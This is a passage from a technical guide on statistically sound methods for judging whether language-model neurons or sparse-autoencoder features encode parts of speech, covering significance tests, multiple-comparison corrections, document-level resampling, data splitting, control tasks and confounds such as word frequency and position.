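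The goodness-of-fit test uses only the firings. It compares the 1,500 nouns and 500 other words with the 340 and 1,660 that the base rate predicts, which gives a statistic of 4,768. When the expected counts come from the same text, this statistic equals the independence statistic multiplied by $1-q$, where $q$ is the unit's firing rate. The two statistics are therefore nearly equal for features that rarely fire, but for a feature that fires on 40% of tokens, the goodness-of-fit statistic is only 60% of the independence statistic. This probably explains why Saki Norouzi and colleagues, who tried both tests on Llama 3 neurons, kept fewer neurons with the goodness-of-fit test.

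Both tests can also cover all 17 tags at once. A low p-value then means that the unit's firings are unevenly distributed over the tags, but it doesn't show which tag is responsible.

Chi-squared tests rely on an approximation that fails when the expected counts are small, and a common rule is to require at least 5 in each cell. Suppose a feature fires three times, always on interjections, which make up 1% of the text. The expected count is 0.03, chi-squared is 297, and the p-value is about 10⁻⁶⁶. The true probability of all three firings landing on interjections by chance is about 0.01³, or one in a million.

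Rare combinations are normal in language data. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012) reports that only 11 of 2,693 word pairs from a 31,777-word sample of financial text were suitable for a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test avoids the chi-squared approximation by calculating the probability from the possible arrangements of the counts. Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, found it more reliable than chi-squared for identifying word pairs because the counts are sparse and uneven.

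### Shuffling the tags

A permutation test simulates chance directly. The researcher keeps the activations in place, shuffles the tags among the tokens, and calculates the unit's score again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_b$ is the score after shuffle $b$. The real arrangement counts as one of the possible arrangements, hence the added 1s. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating claims about the inside of AI systems as statistical inferences, notes that a p-value calculated this way is valid for any number of shuffles. The number only limits how small it can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

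Permutation tests work for any score, including F1, AUC, and the correlation of a tag with a neuron's exact activation values, and they need no minimum count. But shuffling tokens one by one still treats them as independent, as the chi-squared and Fisher tests do.

### A low p-value can go with a tiny effect

For a two-by-two table, chi-squared is the number of tokens times the square of the phi coefficient:

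$$\chi^2=N\varphi^2$$

Any phi other than zero will therefore become significant if the text is long enough. The table shows this for a phi of 0.01:

| Tokens | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

Suppose 17% of a million tokens are nouns, and a feature with this phi fires on 2% of the tokens. By chance, 3,400 of its 20,000 firings would be on nouns, but about 3,930 are, which gives a precision of 19.6%. The association is almost certainly real, but it is too weak for anyone to call this a noun feature.

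One should also expect some association between a unit and parts of speech. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* points out that neighbouring words are generally not independent, so testing their independence doesn't really address an open question. Similarly, a unit that responds to particular words, or to the beginnings of sentences, will fire more often on some parts of speech than on others. With millions of tokens, a low p-value mostly reflects the amount of text.

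Corpus linguists face the same problem when they look for words that are unusually frequent in one collection of texts. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, advises filtering the words by significance and then ranking those that remain by the size of the difference. For units, this means using the p-value only to discard those whose association chance could explain, and ranking the rest by phi or F1. It also helps to set a minimum in advance, such as a phi of 0.1, and test whether the unit is clearly above that rather than above zero.

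### Two million tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this with a BERT model that has learned nothing, because its weights are random. The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the model, summarised each layer's activations as a set of components, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple comparisons, and calls this the easy kind of false discovery because that correction removes it.

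The numbers are much larger for an SAE. With 131,072 features and 17 tags, there are

$$131{,}072\times17=2{,}228{,}224$$

tests. If no feature had any connection with any tag, about 111,000 of them would still have a p-value below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/2,228,224, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. In a long text, weak associations can still pass if the feature fires often, despite the correction's reputation for being too strict. On 100,000 independent tokens, a phi of 0.018 is enough. Rare features are less likely to pass. If nouns make up 17% of the text, a feature that fires only on nouns has to fire at least ten times, because the probability that nine firings all land on nouns by chance is 0.17⁹, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the threshold. For a feature that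 fires only on interjections, at 1% of the text, four firings are enough.

False-discovery-rate control allows some false alarms and limits their expected share of the results. In the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, the researcher sorts all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries she will accept. She then reports the first $k$ results. Suppose 20,000 of the 2,228,224 tests pass with $q$ = 0.05:

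| | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chance of any false alarm | Expected share of false alarms among the results |
| p-value needed | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Likely false alarms | Usually none | Up to about 1,000 of the 20,000 |

Bonferroni suits a claim about one named feature, since the reader wants to know whether that feature's association is real. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for a claim about a group, such as "about 20,000 feature–tag pairs show an association", which is still roughly true if 5% of them are false positives.

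The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers the whole list, so the false discoveries may be concentrated in one rare tag. Running the procedure separately for each tag prevents this, much as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) does for each task. The standard guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and the tests here are dependent because a word tagged as a noun can't also be tagged as a verb. A stricter version that allows any dependence would lower the threshold by a factor of about 15 for this many tests.

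Combining permutation tests with Bonferroni takes a lot of computation, because reaching a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ requires about 45 million shuffles. A faster method is to record the highest score among all the units after each shuffle. A unit passes if its original score is higher than the highest scores from at least 95% of the shuffles, and 1,000 shuffles are usually enough. This works best with a score such as phi and a minimum number of firings. Otherwise, very rare features, whose scores vary most by chance, will determine the threshold for all the others.

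### Fake features as a yardstick

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without looking at the labels, that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. A single classifier then receives both the real features and the knockoffs, and each real feature gets the score

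$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's weight. If a feature has nothing to add, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have scores above $t$. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

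$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with labels for positive and negative film reviews. He kept the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features and set $q$ to 0.1. The method selected 129 features, so at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by the margin required for selection.

Unlike in a chi-squared test, a feature passes a knockoff test only if it adds information that the other features don't already provide, so two near-duplicate noun features may both fail. A feature with a real association can also fail because the sample is too small. This makes it hard to accept Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations.

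Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher. The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when a feature is zero most of the time. The method still looks promising for parts of speech, where many features overlap, but this single experiment doesn't show how well the guarantee holds.

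### Tokens from one document are not independent

A document about hospitals will repeat the word *patient*, and a feature that fires on *patient* will fire each time. Fifty firings in one document are much weaker evidence than fifty spread across fifty documents, but a chi-squared test treats them the same.

Mildenberger explains why this leads to false alarms. The standard tests assume that tokens are drawn one at a time, but real corpora grow by whole documents. If a word is common in a few documents and absent from the rest, adding one document changes its overall frequency much more than adding the same number of separately drawn tokens. Large values of the test statistic therefore occur by chance more often than the usual tables imply. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) also reports that word frequencies fluctuate far more than independent sampling predicts, even after allowing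 for words' tendency to occur in bursts.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike tokens from the same document are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than tokens from different documents, and 1 if they are all identical. With documents of $m$ tokens each, $N$ tokens are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100,000 tokens in 500-token documents with a correlation of 0.02, this is

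$$\frac{100{,}000}{1+499\times0.02}=\frac{100{,}000}{10.98}\approx9{,}100$$

A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it removes 91% of the effective sample.

Dividing chi-squared by the same 10.98 gives a rough correction. For the invented noun feature, chi-squared falls from 4,866 to 443, still far above the Bonferroni threshold of about 31. For a feature that only just passed that threshold, it falls from about 31 to 2.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the feature would not pass even if it were the only one tested.

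This correction should use the $\rho$ of each token's contribution to the association, which differs between units. It is close to zero for a unit that fires on *the* throughout a text, and may be much higher for one that fires on medical nouns. For the same reason, Mildenberger warns that a stricter threshold can't fix the standard tests. Two words can have the same test statistic even when one is far outside the range expected by chance and the other is well within it.

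Neuroscientists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers he examined from one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information for him to be sure.

### Shuffling and resampling whole documents

Mildenberger shuffles documents instead of tokens. To compare a word's frequency in two corpora, he records the word's count in each document and the document's length, pools the documents from both corpora, and randomly splits them into two groups. The differences between the random groups show how large a difference chance can produce. The same procedure can test whether a unit fires more often in fiction than in news, provided the documents are of similar length.

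Part-of-speech tags change from word to word, so the procedure needs a small change. A researcher could take 500 tokens from each of 200 documents and randomly reassign the tag sequences among the documents, pairing each document's activations with tags from another. This keeps repeated firings and clusters of nouns intact and breaks only the link between activations and tags. She calculates the unit's score after each shuffle and uses the same p-value formula as before.

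The number of documents matters more than the number of tokens here. Five documents allow only 120 pairings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120, however long the documents are. Chapters of the same novel should count as one document because, according to *Statistical laws in linguistics*, words in books show correlations over long distances.

The document-level bootstrap measures uncertainty about the size of an effect. The researcher draws 200 documents at random, with replacement, from her 200 and calculates phi for the sample. She repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. A phi of 0.22 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.24 is stable, while an interval from 0.03 to 0.40 suggests that a few documents account for most of the association.

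*Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) compared several methods for deciding whether an apparent change in word frequencies is significant. In simulations with no real change, every method except the bootstrap over whole documents produced false positives more often than it should have. The paper attributes this to the dependence between words in the same document. The simulations concern changes over time, not neurons, but the same dependence affects tests on neurons.

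Neither method corrects for words that recur in every document, so a unit that detects only *the* will still pass as a determiner unit.

### Choosing and scoring units on the same text

Even a real association can look stronger than it is when the feature was chosen as the best of many. Suppose 1,000 features all have a true precision of 0.60 for nouns, and each fires 100 times in a text. The highest measured precision will be about 0.76 by luck alone, and that feature's precision will probably fall back to about 0.60 on new text. A paper that reports 0.76 therefore overstates how strongly the feature favours nouns.

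Even when no feature is related to the part of speech, the highest phi rises as the number of independent tokens falls. Among 131,072 unrelated features that fire fairly often, it will typically be about 0.014 on 100,000 independent tokens. If those tokens are dependent and carry only as much information as 9,100 independent ones, it rises to about 0.047. On 1,000 independent tokens, it would be about 0.14.

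In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this mistake "double dipping", meaning using the same data to select something and then to test it. They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of the 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 that they examined, although they did not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

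They also showed how large the distortion can be. In one experiment, they used all the data to select places in the brain whose activity differed between conditions, such as two tasks that people performed while looking at pictures. They then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It identified the task more than 90% of the time, but they got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, because the selection had already used the test data. When they selected the places without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75%, still well above chance.

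It is easy to test a probe on data that was already used to choose its neurons. A researcher may rank all of a model's neurons on the full corpus, keep the top 50, and then train a probe on one half of the corpus and test it on the other. The test half is not independent, because the ranking included it.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B there. The difference should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. Places where noise raised the response to A were more likely to pass the test, so the region seemed to favour A.

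A study of units could have the same problem. If a researcher selects features that distinguish nouns from determiners and then compares nouns with verbs on the same text, chance firings on nouns will bias the second comparison too. Selecting features without using the tags, as Enkhbayar does by choosing the most active ones, avoids this bias. So does reporting the scores of all units, provided the paper doesn't then single out the best one.

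### Splitting the text into three parts

The usual remedy is to divide the documents into three parts before starting:

| Part | Share of documents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 60% | Train probes, rank units, choose candidates |
| Validation | 20% | Set the firing threshold, the size of the group and other options |
| Test | 20% | Calculate the final scores, p-values and confidence intervals |

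The data should be split by document, because sentences from the same document share topics and repeated words. Guo and colleagues use a simpler two-part split. They chose candidate SAE features on 7,063 prompts and measured every effect on a separate 1,755 prompts.

Splitting the text also reduces the number of tests to correct for. If 20 candidates remain after the first two parts, each with one tag, the final test needs a correction for 20 comparisons instead of 2,228,224. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0025, which a document-level permutation test can reach with only 399 shuffles.

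Selecting units on one part of the corpus and scoring them on another leaves a smaller sample for the final scores, which is a problem for rare features and rare tags. If more tagged text isn't available, cross-validation makes better use of the corpus. The researcher divides the documents into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn, repeating the whole selection each time without the test part. Every document then contributes to the final score. Because different rounds may choose different units, that score measures how well the selection method works, not how well one particular unit does.

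The score on the test part is unbiased only if the researcher has not used that part to make any choices. If she sees a disappointing result, changes the firing threshold and tests again, she has used the test part for selection and needs new text to get an unbiased score.

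## Separating the category from the word, its frequency and its position

Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains 8,000 determiners, and 5,000 of them are *the*. A unit that fires on every *the* and nowhere else has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.77 as a determiner unit. But its recall on the other 3,000 determiners, such as *a*, *this* and *every*, is zero.

A unit that really followed the category could have a lower F1. Compare an invented unit that fires on 60% of the occurrences of every determiner and on 0.5% of all other words:

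| | Fires only on *the* | Fires on 60% of each determiner |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Recall on determiners other than *the* | 0 | 0.60 |

A search that ranks units by F1 would put the word detector first. Testing on new documents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because *the* is just as common there.

### Control tasks

A probe can make the same mistake by learning which words usually have which tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get this way. Their method is the control task mentioned earlier, in which every occurrence of a word type $v$ has the same random label $C(v)$:

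$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

For example, *dog* might always be labeled a conjunction and *the* a verb. Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels from the distribution of the real tags, so each label was about as common in one task as in the other.

A perfect memoriser scores below 100% on the control task because it must guess the labels of words that were not in its training text. If 3% of test tokens are new words and guessing the most common label is right for 15% of them, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%.

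The experiment used the Penn Treebank and the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model made of LSTMs. These are some of the results, in percent, with selectivity as the gap between the two accuracies:

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 dimensions | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
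| One hidden layer with 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate at tagging than the linear probe, but it could memorise far more. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 dimensions barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

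Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to extract close to the input.

Researchers still use this control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging to check whether a probe has only learned that the word *walk* is a verb.

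### What selectivity leaves open

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks are too unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best possible probe for such a task is a lookup table. They also question penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language.

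Selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods when they were applied to a model with random weights. This suggests that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity can mean that the probe is powerful, that the activations make words easy to identify, or both.

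*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels assigned arbitrarily to each word take many more bits than labels that follow a simple pattern, even if a probe eventually learns all the arbitrary ones. According to the paper, this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

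A control for a single unit has to work differently, because a unit has no weights to train. One option is to make up a category from random words whose frequencies are similar to those of the determiners, so that one word, perhaps *of*, accounts for 63% of the category's tokens. The researcher then searches all the units for the one with the highest F1 on this category. If the SAE has a feature that fires on every *of* and nothing else, that feature will have an F1 of 0.77, the same as the best determiner unit in the opening example. The determiner score is then no evidence of grammar. Repeating this with 100 made-up categories would show how high a unit can score by responding to particular words alone.

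### How much the word alone reveals

Pimentel and colleagues measured the contribution of context in bits. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a word's tag before one knows anything about the word. $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once a probe has the model's activation $R$, and $H(T\mid c(R))$ is what remains if the probe has only information about the word type. The gain from context is

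$$G=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

They estimated these quantities for multilingual BERT with the most accurate probes they could train. For English, the results were:

| Information available to the probe | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.61 |
| The word's identity | 0.64 |
| The word's fastText vector | 0.39 |
| BERT's activation for the word in its sentence | 0.23 |

Knowing the word removes 82% of the uncertainty about its part of speech. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence, but it gives similar words similar vectors, which helps the probe with words that are rare in its training text. BERT removes only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

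BERT's estimate was better than fastText's in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9% in each, and slightly worse in the other six. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, since in theory BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the word itself. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging may be a poor test of how much syntax a model represents.

### Random labels and sparse features

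Bondielli and colleagues ran a control task on SAE features from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. Their probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro-F1 of 0.42 when each word type had a random tag, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 on the real tags. The text of their preprint gives the macro-F1 on the real tags as 0.97, but the table gives 0.78, and only the table's figure is consistent with the gap of 34 to 37 points reported in the text.

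They conclude that lexical identity plays "a minor role". Their own baselines make this hard to accept:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

At layer 0, each token has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. The probe on these vectors therefore uses only information from the token itself, and it performs as well as the probe on SAE features.

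Both results can be true because real tags, unlike random labels, follow similarities between words. *Dog* and *cat* probably have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned to tag *dog* as a noun will tend to tag *cat* correctly too. Learning a random label for *dog* doesn't help with *cat*. The 34-point gap in accuracy therefore shows that the probe does more than memorise words one at a time, but not that it uses the sentence.

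Context seems to matter in the original activations from layer 30, where the error rate is 8% instead of 12%. The SAE probe may also use context, since two probes with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Comparing the SAE and layer-0 probes on ambiguous words would help settle this. The layer-0 probe has to give the same tag to *drink* in "a drink" and "to drink", so an SAE probe that distinguished the two would be using context.

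A probe could get close to the control accuracy of 0.54 by memorising only the hundred or so common words and punctuation marks that make up about half of ordinary English text. These account for most determiner tokens but only a minority of noun tokens, so memorisation could explain nearly all of the probe's success on determiners and much less of its success on nouns. To check, one could calculate control accuracy separately for words that are really determiners, nouns and so on.

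### Models that have learned nothing

Another baseline is a model with random weights. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features and tested the descriptions.

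In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. In another test, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that *the* never had the same embedding twice, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

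Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log_2 p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $w$, calculated from the feature's strongest examples. A feature that fires only on *the* has an entropy of 0 bits. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight determiners has an entropy of 3 bits, and one spread evenly over 1,000 nouns has about 10. Entropy tended to be low in the random models, where features fired on one or a few tokens, but it rose from layer to layer in the trained models. A feature that fires on unrelated words also has high entropy, so researchers should report precision as well.

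These results concern descriptions of features rather than parts of speech, but they also bear on the determiner example. An SAE trained on a random model may well contain a feature for *the*, which would have an F1 of 0.77 for determiners. Closed classes could also appear to need fewer features than open ones in a random model. Bondielli and colleagues did not include a random-model baseline. Repeating their analysis on a Llama model with random weights would show how much of the difference between open and closed classes comes from the vocabulary alone.

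Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. A unit from a trained model can still be a category unit if it passes tests that the best unit from a random model fails.

This comparison can be misleading if it uses accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained LSTM, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe seems to have relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

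*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead of the model. In two of its three baselines, either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains. A part-of-speech study could use the same baselines. If the best determiner feature scores just as high with a random encoder, the score is no evidence that the SAE learned to detect determiners.

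### Other properties that resemble a part of speech

A unit can also follow some other property that happens to be more common in one category.

| Property | Tags it may resemble | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | DET and ADP for common words, PROPN for rare ones | Compare words of similar frequency |
| First position in the input | PRON, DET | Put other text in front |
| Capital letter | PROPN | Write names in lower case |
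| No space before the token | PUNCT, PART | Put ordinary words after an opening bracket |
| Word ending | Plural nouns, ADV | Use words with a misleading ending |
| Previous word | NOUN | Test nouns without a determiner |
| Genre | NOUN, X | Score each genre separately |

**Frequency.** Suppose the 50 most common words make up 40,000 of the 100,000 tokens in the opening example, including 7,000 of the 8,000 determiners. A unit fires on 90% of these common words and on 10% of all others, whatever their part of speech:

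| | Determiners | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most common words | 90% of 7,000 | 90% of 33,000 |
| Rarer words | 10% of 1,000 | 10% of 59,000 |
| All words | 80% | 39% |

Overall, the unit fires twice as often on determiners as on other words, but the difference disappears within each row. A researcher can control for frequency by pairing each determiner with a non-determiner of similar frequency and comparing how often the unit fires on each. This is difficult for *the*, because few words are as common. The only matches may be *of*, *and*, *to* and the comma, and a unit could distinguish *the* from those four without tracking any grammatical category.

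A feature that responds to the first position can be mistaken for a pronoun feature when the test sentences begin with pronouns. The short test sentences of Bondielli and colleagues begin with *I* or *There*, which UD tags as pronouns, and some features fired on these words. When the researchers put "1." in front, as in "1. I saw the cute cat", the activations moved from the pronoun to the number. They show one example and report the same result in every case they tried.

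The same problem can affect results from a corpus. Bondielli and colleagues gave the model each GUM sentence separately, so about 6% of all words were the first in their input. If a quarter of sentences begin with a pronoun, a feature that fires on every first word and nothing else would have a precision of 0.25 for pronouns, nearly three times their base rate of 8.6%. Leaving out the first token of each input removes this effect. Processing whole documents also removes it, except at the first token of each document. Neither method removes every effect of position, because Sun and colleagues found dense features that track position, particularly in early layers.

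Many tokenizers have separate tokens for *The*, *the*, and *the* with a space before it. A unit may respond to only one of them, or to capital letters in general. To test a proper-noun unit, one can write *london* in lower case and capitalise ordinary words, as in a headline. A unit that responds to capitals will miss *london* and fire on the capitalised ordinary words. Failure to fire on *london* is less clear evidence on its own, because lower-case names are unusual and the model may not recognise them as names.

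Spaces can cause similar confusion for punctuation and particles. Commas and *n't* usually follow the previous word directly, so a unit that detects tokens without a space before them may look like a punctuation or particle unit. Such a unit should also fire on *dog* in "(dog)", but a real punctuation unit should not.

In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the more powerful probes often labeled names ending in *-s* as plural when the Penn Treebank tags them as singular, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probes made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the powerful probes combined separate signals for "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the model may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should use the best probe available, since more powerful probes are more accurate overall.

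Irregular words make a good test for a single unit. A plural-noun unit should fire on *children* and *mice* but not on the verb *barks* or the singular noun *lens*. English has few irregular plurals, so a researcher may need to write extra sentences to get a reliable result.

A unit that fires on any word after *the* will often fire on nouns, but it will also fire on *old* in "the old dog" and miss *dogs* in "she likes dogs". Scoring it separately on non-nouns that follow *the* and on nouns that don't distinguishes it from a noun unit.

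A unit may respond both to a word and to its neighbours. When Bondielli and colleagues added an adjective to their test sentences, the activity of the noun features changed slightly. Adding *loyal* to "There is a dog" made more adjective features active, though some were already active in sentences without an adjective. This is partly expected, because a model's representation of a noun can include information about the words around it.

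Differences between genres can make a unit seem associated with a part of speech when it isn't. Suppose a unit fires on 30% of tokens in course syllabuses and 3% in fiction, regardless of the word. Nouns make up 30% of the syllabuses and 12% of the fiction. In a corpus with equal amounts of both, 28% of the unit's firings will be on nouns, compared with a base rate of 21%, even though there is no association within either genre. Calculating the score for each genre and averaging the results prevents this error, but rare tags may then have too few examples in each genre.

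### Testing on different words

Researchers can rule out a word detector by choosing a unit using some words and testing it on others, which means splitting the vocabulary instead of the documents. For nouns, they could use half of the word types to choose the unit and its threshold, and calculate recall on the other half.

Related forms such as *dog* and *dogs* should be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a unit that detects the letters *dog* would appear to generalize to a new word. Shared endings are harder to deal with because a unit that detects *-ness* will fire on both *kindness* and *darkness*, even though they are different words. One solution is to keep all words with the same ending on the same side of the split.

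This method works poorly for determiners because GUM has only 30 determiner forms, and the half that includes *the* contains most of the tokens. A researcher can instead leave out one form at a time, choosing the unit on 29 forms and testing it on the thirtieth. Even then, a unit that fires on the spelling *th* could appear to generalise from *the* and *this* to *those*.

The language model and the SAE were also both trained on text containing the held-out words, so a high score doesn't show that the unit would respond correctly to an unfamiliar word.

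A simpler remedy is to average recall over word types:

$$R_{\text{type}}=\frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{w\in V_t}\frac{\text{firings on } w \text{ with tag } t}{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ with tag } t}$$

where $V_t$ is the set of word types that occur with tag $t$. If the 8,000 determiners in the opening example have 30 different forms, the *the* detector has a type-averaged recall of 1/30, or 0.03, although its ordinary recall is 0.63. The unit that fires on 60% of every determiner scores 0.60 on both measures.

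This average gives a word that occurs once as much weight as *the*, so a single typing error or wrong tag can noticeably change it. Requiring at least ten occurrences per word type makes the average more stable but excludes many nouns, since the average noun form in GUM occurs only about five times. The ordinary and type-averaged scores measure different things, so a paper should report both.

### The same word as a noun and a verb

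Ambiguous words provide a stricter test because the spelling stays the same while the part of speech changes. Suppose a text contains *drink* 1,000 times:

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Share with firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun (400 uses) | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Verb (600 uses) | 30 | 570 | 5% |

The unit fires ten times as often when *drink* is a noun as when it is a verb. The word's spelling, frequency and ending are the same in both uses, so they can't explain the difference. A detector for the word itself would fire about equally often on both.

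Bondielli and colleagues found that their verb features sometimes fired on nouns, and they connect this to pairs like "to drink" and "the drink". The published figures combine all words, so we can't tell from them how well the features separate the two uses of a word like "drink".

Testing one ambiguous word is not enough, since its noun and verb uses may also differ in meaning. *Watch* as a noun is often a device worn on the wrist, so a unit for jewellery would fire more often on the noun than on the verb. A better test uses perhaps 50 ambiguous words and counts how many show the same preference. If the unit had no real preference, the chance that it would fire more often on the noun for at least 40 of the 50 words is roughly one in 80,000.

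People should check the tags, as with any ambiguous word, and the words before *drink* have to make its part of speech clear. The method is therefore hard to apply to determiners such as *this* and *that*, whose tag usually depends on the next word.

The preceding word can also produce a false result. *Drink* often follows *a* or *the* when it is a noun and *to* or a pronoun when it is a verb, so a unit that fires after *a* would pass the test. Comparing uses with the same preceding word avoids this, though it leaves fewer examples.

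### Invented words

The model cannot have memorised a usual tag for an invented word. If a noun unit fires on *blick* in "she bought a blick" but not in "they blick every day", the unit must be responding to the context.

With invented words, the ending and the context can also point to different parts of speech. *-Ness* is typical of nouns and *-ify* of verbs:

| | After *the* | After *they* |
|---|---|---|
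| *blickness* | noun ending, noun context | noun ending, verb context |
| *blickify* | verb ending, noun context | verb ending, verb context |

A unit that responds to the ending will fire on both uses of *blickness*, while a unit that responds to the context will fire on both words after *the*. Many units may respond partly to each, and firing most strongly on "the blickness" would suggest that both cues matter.

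The main difficulty is that the tokenizer will split most invented words, so the researcher should use the activation on the last piece. Some of the pieces may also be real words with their own usual part of speech. Sentences with invented words are unlike most of the model's training text, so failing this test is weaker evidence against a unit than passing it is in the unit's favour.

### Contrast sentences

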